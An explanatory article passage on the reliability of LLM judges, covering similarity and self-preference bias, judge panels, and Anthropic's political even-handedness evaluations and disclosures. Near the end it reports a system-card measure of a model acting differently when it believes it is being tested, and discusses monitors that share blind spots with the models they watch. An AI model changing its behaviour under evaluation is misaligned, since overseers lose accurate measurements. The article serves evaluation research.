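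In the example, the judge and the model give the same answer to 64 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.64. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 of the questions by both being right, and on 0.2 × 0.4 / 3 by picking the same wrong option. This gives a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of about 0.51 and a similarity of about 0.27. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means that they are identical. (The full version uses the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its final choice.)

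Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges, which then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and its score from that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were significant for all nine judges.

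In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. When given answer options, Qwen2.5-7B had been right less often than Llama, 41% of the time compared with 51%.

This doesn't show that judges favor similar models, because a judge may share their mistakes, as in the studies of self-preference. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it comes from the multiple-choice version of the questions. Still, excluding a judge's own model from a leaderboard isn't enough to prevent the problem. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

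### What several judges can still add

Choosing judges that make different mistakes can improve a panel's accuracy. In the 32-judge study, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with weaker ones that made different mistakes. They always found a replacement that improved accuracy, usually by less than a point, but they chose and tested the panels on the same items. The choice of judges can also change which model wins. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from all four model families favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the mix of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that weighted each family equally.

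Panels seem to work better when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models helped to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem, all written by one model. Their consensus was the best selection method on every benchmark that wasn't already nearly solved. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it achieved the highest score possible with the available solutions. Independent mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong number, so agreement on a numerical answer is stronger evidence than agreement on a choice between two answers. The paper still found some shared errors that consensus couldn't remove.

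UDA, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses a panel to correct its individual members. Ten models answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and judged one another's answers, which gave each judge its own Elo ratings of all ten. After each comparison, an ordinary Elo system updates a model's rating $R$ by

$$R \leftarrow R + K(r - \hat p)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat p$ is the chance of winning predicted from the current ratings, and $K$ is a constant. In UDA, a small neural network sets $K$ separately for each comparison and replaces $r$ with a number between 0 and 1. The network receives a numerical description of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the question, so it can give less credit to an answer because it resembles the judge's. It learns to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges, without any human labels.

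On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, a plain average of the ten judges' scores had a correlation of 0.89, so UDA is useful mainly for improving a single judge.

A version of the correction without access to the judge's own answer made the judges agree even more closely with one another, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

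*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as an auditor instead of another voter. The auditor reads the first judge's reasoning and verdict, then gives the final verdict. The paper tests this on multiple-choice questions with added misleading remarks, such as a claim that most people or leading experts prefer a wrong option. The first judge was always Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

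| Final answer from | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

The best auditor depends on the bias. GPT-4o was the best for three of the four biases, but it didn't help when users stated their own opinion. For that bias, GLM-5 raised accuracy by 23.5 points. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the misleading remarks well when it answered alone, but it was a poor auditor. When the bias was majority opinion, it did far worse as an auditor than either model did alone, and the experiment doesn't show why.

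Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor according to the type of bias. On held-out questions, this gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no auditor. The method requires knowing in advance which bias a question contains. It also did no better than a good single judge, since Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions. Auditing therefore makes most sense for a developer who can't replace the first judge.

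### A bias that every judge shares

Disagreement between judges can reveal a bias that only some of them have. To see why it can't reveal a bias they all have, write judge $k$'s score for model $m$ as

$$s_{km} = q_m + b_m + e_{km}$$

where $q_m$ is the quality of the model's answers, $b_m$ is a bonus that every judge gives the model, and $e_{km}$ is judge $k$'s own error. The difference between two judges' scores for the model is $e_{1m} - e_{2m}$, which contains neither quality nor the shared bonus. The average over many judges approaches $q_m + b_m$ if their own errors cancel. No calculation based only on these scores can separate the two parts, so a model that every judge overrates looks exactly like a better model.

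Pulling judges towards their average therefore can't remove a shared bias. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 60, 30 and 0 Elo points. Full alignment leaves each of them overrating it by 30 points. The average bias is unchanged, and the one accurate judge has become inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues prove that alignment never increases the total size of the judges' biases, but in this example the total stays at 90 points. They acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

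Agreement between judges from two developers, such as Claude and GPT-5, is evidence against a bias that only one of them has, but both could still overrate confident prose, or a model trained on text like their own.

Finding a shared bias requires information from outside the panel, which can come from reference labels or from altered copies that change $b_m$ but not $q_m$. A unanimous panel that contradicts the labels isn't necessarily wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had apparently failed, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed.

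*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel with a strong shared bias. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and judged one another's feedback. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. When each judge misses most of the bad answers, the jury theorem implies that a majority vote will miss even more. If 14 independent judges each catch a quarter of the bad answers, a majority vote catches only about 1% of them.

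In the study, a majority vote reduced the largest error in any model's estimated score only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. But AICET couldn't have justified that rule from the votes alone, because a panel that rarely objects may be too lenient or may be grading good work. It could tell which because people had checked the feedback from six of the models. Using the human labels for five models to estimate each judge's error rates reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of human work.

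## What Anthropic published about its own judges, and what a full disclosure contains

Most people who read a model's score never see the judge's verdicts, so they depend on what the developer publishes about the judge. Anthropic is a useful case because it often uses one Claude model to judge another and has published some checks of those judges.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of six models

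Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views alike. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each covering one topic from two sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. The pairs span 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the two answers on three criteria. The first is even-handedness, meaning that both answers engage with the request and offer similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The other two criteria are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to help.

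| Evaluated model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Two rivals scored higher than either Claude model, which is some evidence against strong favouritism, though an impartial judge might have put them further ahead. Anthropic describes the top four models as similar. By the usual formula, the 3-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 has a margin of about ±1.6 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it. But the formula treats the pairs as independent even though many share a topic, and Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by more than the published intervals.

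The models also answered under different conditions. Both Claude models had the Claude.ai system prompt, standing instructions that tell them to be even-handed in much the way the test measures. Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Even a perfect judge would not correct for these unequal conditions.

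An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours, either. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, which means about 81 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether all 81 favoured one party or were split evenly between the two, and Anthropic doesn't report in its post how many favoured each.

Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%. The correction moved the model from below Llama 4 to second place on that measure. Anthropic recorded the old figure, the new one and the date in a change log, so anyone who had cited the first version could see what had changed.

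### What agreement between judges shows

Anthropic had two other judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, grade a subsample. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models were substantially more consistent than people.

Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six scores in the table average 89.5%, and two judges that each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on 81% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.68 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. These figures are rough because GPT-5 may have passed a different share of pairs.

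A reader can't tell whether the models were more consistent than people without knowing how many pairs the human graders passed, and that number is missing too. If half the pairs that people graded were uneven, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, higher than either figure for the models. If only about a tenth were uneven, as in the main test, kappa would be about 0.20.

Human disagreement may also be informative. A conservative and a liberal can read the same two essays and disagree about whether both sides got a fair hearing. Two language models trained on much of the same text might agree because they share the same view of fairness. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the human graders, so readers can't calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity or J, or a corrected score, from it.

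Anthropic also correlated the judges' overall scores for the models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The correlations with GPT-5 were lower for refusals (0.82) and opposing perspectives (0.76). Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the judge.

A correlation across only six models is a weak test when one of them scores far below the rest. If a second judge also gave 66% to Llama 4 but exactly reversed the scores of the other five, so that GPT-5 got 97% and Gemini 89%, its correlation with the first judge would still be 0.90. A correlation of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that Llama 4 came last, but weak evidence about the order of the others.

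GPT-5 was also one of the evaluated models, so it isn't a neutral second judge either. Each of the three judges graded some of its own answers. A judge from a company with no model in the comparison would have been easier to trust.

The check was also small. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts. Even if it graded 250 pairs for each model, disagreement on 8% of them would put a margin of about ±3.5 points on the difference between the two judges' scores for one model, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place. The check could have detected a large bonus for Claude models that GPT-5 didn't also give, but not a bonus of 2 points.

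### The disagreement over Llama 4

The two judges' scores differed most for Llama 4, and Anthropic's staff read the answers to find out why. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude had marked as failing. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex and people disagree. In others, one side got a clearly better argued or better organised answer.

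Claude seems to have been right by the published definition, which requires both answers in an even-handed pair to engage with the request and have similar depth. But Anthropic didn't publish how many of these cases there were or how many of Claude's own verdicts its staff considered wrong. The discrepancy also shows why a single agreement rate can mislead. Agreement can be 92% overall but much lower on one model, and differences in error rates between models distort a ranking.

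Some of the disagreement may come from how the verdicts were recorded. Sonnet 4.5's verdict depends on whether the probability it assigns to the next token passes a threshold. Token probabilities weren't available for GPT-5, so Anthropic used GPT-5's written verdicts and couldn't match the two judges' thresholds exactly. If Sonnet 4.5 gives a pair a 0.6 probability of being even-handed, the pair passes with a threshold of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.7. Two judges could therefore rank every pair identically and still disagree on some verdicts because their thresholds differ.

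Publishing the scores at several thresholds would show how much they depend on the threshold chosen. If Llama 4 scored 66% at one threshold and 80% at a slightly lower one, readers would know to treat its score with caution.

### The 99% score of October 2026

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on pre-release tests, with each major model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. In October, Anthropic published the post *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the machine-run outlet The Stochastic Parrot, the post gives Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 an even-handedness score of 99%. The outlet checked five Anthropic pages and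 did not find the number of prompt pairs, the judge or a confidence interval for that score.

The new figure is higher than the 94% Sonnet 4.5 scored in 2025. Without the judge's name, a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from better answers rather than a more lenient judge.

A high score also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. A judge that passes every even-handed pair but also passes four out of five uneven ones would give 99% to a model that is even-handed on only 95% of pairs. Specificity is hard to measure here because a model that scores 99% provides few uneven pairs to label. Llama 4's answers would provide many more, but their faults may be easier for the judge to detect than the subtler faults of a newer model.

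Testing the judge on altered answers would avoid this problem with little extra work. An evaluator could take 200 pairs that people consider even-handed, delete half the arguments from the conservative answer in 100 of them and from the liberal answer in the other 100, and count how many cuts the judge detects in each group. If it detected 90 of the cuts to conservative answers but only 70 of the cuts to liberal ones, the judge would have a political bias. Swapping the order of the two answers would similarly test for position bias. Anthropic's 2025 post reports neither test.

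The Stochastic Parrot tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its own 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts, using judges from other developers. Qwen3.8-27B rated Sonnet even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each even-handed on 35. These results suggest no obvious problem, but they neither confirm nor contradict the 99%, because the confidence intervals run from 82% to 100% and the prompts differ from Anthropic's.

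Repeated runs were more informative than the totals. On one pair of prompts, about an email to a neighbour, GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. A test that runs each prompt once could easily miss such a difference or show one that was due to chance.

### A test that changes only the label

Anthropic has also tested whether its models favour a text because they believe Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which a Claude model rates transcripts and the researchers measure whether it rates them more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, measurably favoured transcripts attributed to Claude. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell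 in between.

Only the label changes, so the quality of the text can't explain a difference in the rating. The test is relevant to Anthropic's safety audits, in which a Claude model may grade another Claude model's behaviour and know whose it is.

However, the test can't detect a preference for Claude's style. Let $q$ be the rating that a transcript deserves, $s$ the bonus that the judge gives for a style like its own, and $\ell$ the bonus for the label. The test measures

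$$(q + s + \ell) - (q + s) = \ell$$

The style is present in both versions, so its effect cancels out. If a transcript deserves a 6 and the judge adds 1 point for style and 0.1 for the label, the judge gives it 7.1 with the label and 7.0 without. The measured bias is 0.1 points, although the judge overrates the labeled transcript by 1.1.

Recognition can hide a bias in a similar way. If a judge already recognises Claude's writing, the label won't change its rating, however strongly it favours Claude. A small effect could therefore mean either that the judge is impartial or that it recognised the writing without the label.

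A 0.2-point bonus doesn't affect the difference between two Claude models if the judge gives both the same bonus. But it would reverse the order if the judge compared a Claude model with a rival that would otherwise be only 0.1 points ahead.

To measure a preference for style, a researcher would need unlabelled transcripts by several models and an independent rating of each. Suppose people give Claude's transcripts and other models' transcripts the same average score, 6.0, while the Claude judge gives Claude's an average of 7.0 and the others 6.2. The judge's scores are 0.2 points too high for every model and a further 0.8 points too high for Claude. This comparison would measure the total preference for Claude, though the cause could be style, recognition or shared mistakes.

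Anthropic seems to have kept testing for biases of this kind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on self-serving bias.

### A judge's score in the newest system card

Another measurement in the same card depends even more on a judge. It measures how often Mythos 5.2 internally treats a situation as a test and acts on that. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice.

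By this measure, 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness is. It also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

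A reader would also need the judge's error rates. If the judge had the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 used in the earlier worked example, the 43% would correct to about 22% and the 36% to 10%. Both rates would then be much lower than reported, and the increase between the two models would be larger. Reference labels are especially hard to obtain here, because people can't directly observe whether a model internally regards a situation as a test. Researchers could instead use transcripts from models whose awareness they had deliberately increased or suppressed.

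### The case against judges from the same family

The label test checks for favouritism, but a judge can also misjudge a related model without favouring it. Garg notes that the best monitor for a model may be one built on the same base model, because earlier research found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even when the other models learned from identical data. But Garg also notes that such a monitor may share the model's dispositions, values and blind spots.

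Political even-handedness shows how this could happen. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to train Claude towards traits such as discussing political topics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances. Anthropic defined what counts as even-handed, trained Claude to meet that definition, wrote the grading prompt and used a Claude model as the judge. If the training taught Claude to regard a loaded term as neutral, Claude might use the term in its answers, and the Claude judge might overlook it.

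Garg's own experiment found that judges only slightly favoured models from the same family. That is reassuring about inflated scores for related models, but it doesn't rule out blind spots, since a judge that overlooks a fault in every model's answers still helps the models that have it.

In the 2025 post, Anthropic responds with the GPT-5 check and a warning that other judges might give different scores. Anthropic also released the prompts, the judge's instructions and the implementation, so that critics can repeat the evaluation with any judge. This is a good answer to the concern about assumptions peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't settle the concern about assumptions that Claude and GPT-5 share. The two models' errors may well be correlated, as they are on other tasks.

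Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side "would recognize and support", and only people on that side can say whether it has. Their judgments would probably be a better reference. A calibration set for this evaluation would need graders with different political views, and it should keep their labels separate. If conservative graders pass 85% of a sample and liberal graders pass 97%, a majority vote would hide that difference, which is the most useful result.

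### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July 2026 guidance, which covers model judges directly. The network asks evaluators to validate a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample and to check its bias and calibration. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement, and considering prediction-powered inference. It says evaluators should use the same judge and criteria for every model they compare, and report the uncertainty of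 the results.

Much of the guidance concerns records. Evaluators should keep the logs of both the judge and the evaluated model, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring settings and an identifier for the exact code version. If they change the rubric after reading early answers, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

They should also adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. The Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, though the right split depends on the size of the test. The same precaution makes sense for a judge's threshold. If a developer tries ten thresholds and keeps the one that best matches human verdicts, the agreement on those items will overstate how well the judge does on new ones.

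Two gaps limit how far this guidance applies to a case like Anthropic's. The Network excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, including tests of political even-handedness and most alignment audits. It also asks evaluators to check the judge for bias, but doesn't specifically ask them to disclose whether the judge and the evaluated model share a developer or training data.

### Google's three-part audit

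Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises its three parts:

- To test stability, a developer has the judge score the same output several times and calculates the variance. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- To validate the judge, the developer compares it with expert human verdicts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the items are good.
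- To reduce dependence on one judge, the developer has separate judges score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and runs at least two different models on the same output.

The advice on chance agreement applies to Anthropic's 92% figure, which isn't corrected for chance. The earlier tests of position bias showed that stability alone doesn't rule out bias.

Separating the criteria is meant to prevent what Google calls a halo effect, where polished writing raises the score for accuracy too. A developer can test whether the separation works by improving only the formatting and checking whether the accuracy score changes.

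Google also suggests that checking whether two models agree can help teams notice when evaluation quality is declining, without immediate human review. This works if only one of the models gets worse, but it can't reveal a fault that both miss, so periodic human checks are still needed.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each evaluated model and the difference between the J values, both with confidence intervals. Neither Lagonsin's summary of Google's audit nor the Network's guidance mentions these figures.

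### What a reader needs

The table combines these recommendations and compares them with Anthropic's 2025 post on even-handedness.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score and number of items | Reverse or replace a correction | Yes |
| Judge version and instructions | Repeat the judging | Yes |
| Interval for the raw score | Allow for sampling error | Yes |
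| Results from an unrelated judge | Look for a bias that only one judge has | Partly: GPT-5 was also an evaluated model |
| Judge's agreement with reference labels | Estimate sensitivity, specificity and J | No |
| Separate error rates for each model | See whether a comparison is fair | No |
| Corrected score and its interval | Allow for the judge's known errors | No |
| Kinship of judge and evaluated model | Decide which biases to suspect | Yes for the developer |
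| Biases not tested | Know what the score may still contain | Partly |

Anthropic published more than enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The missing items all depend on human labels for the judge's verdicts, which are the most expensive part. A developer without such labels can publish the raw score, but should say that nobody has measured the judge's errors. Publishing a score corrected with error rates measured elsewhere would be worse, because the score would look more reliable than it is.

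A disclosure should separately state how the judge and the evaluated model are related, even if the scores have been corrected. If people label a random sample of the evaluated model's own answers, PPI++ corrects the average score for family bias and preference leakage too, at least relative to those people's judgments. But the correction applies only to that model and that kind of question. Readers still need to know how the two models are related if they want to use the same judge for another model or trust its verdict on a single answer.

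A disclosure can cover all this briefly. The specimen below describes an invented medical test and uses the judge from the earlier worked example:

> Judge Y passed 60% of Model X's 1,000 answers (95% interval: 57% to 63%). After correction with PPI++, the score is 50% (44% to 56%). For calibration, two doctors labelled 200 other answers by Model X, chosen at random from the same question pool, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They resolved disagreements by discussion. The judge's J was 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71). We used version 2.1 of Judge Y and have published its prompt and verdicts. The same developer made both models, and Model X's training data include text by Judge Y. Tests on altered copies of answers showed that the judge had a small bias towards longer ones. We did not test for formatting bias, for a preference for Judge Y's own style, or for errors that the doctors and the judge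 share.
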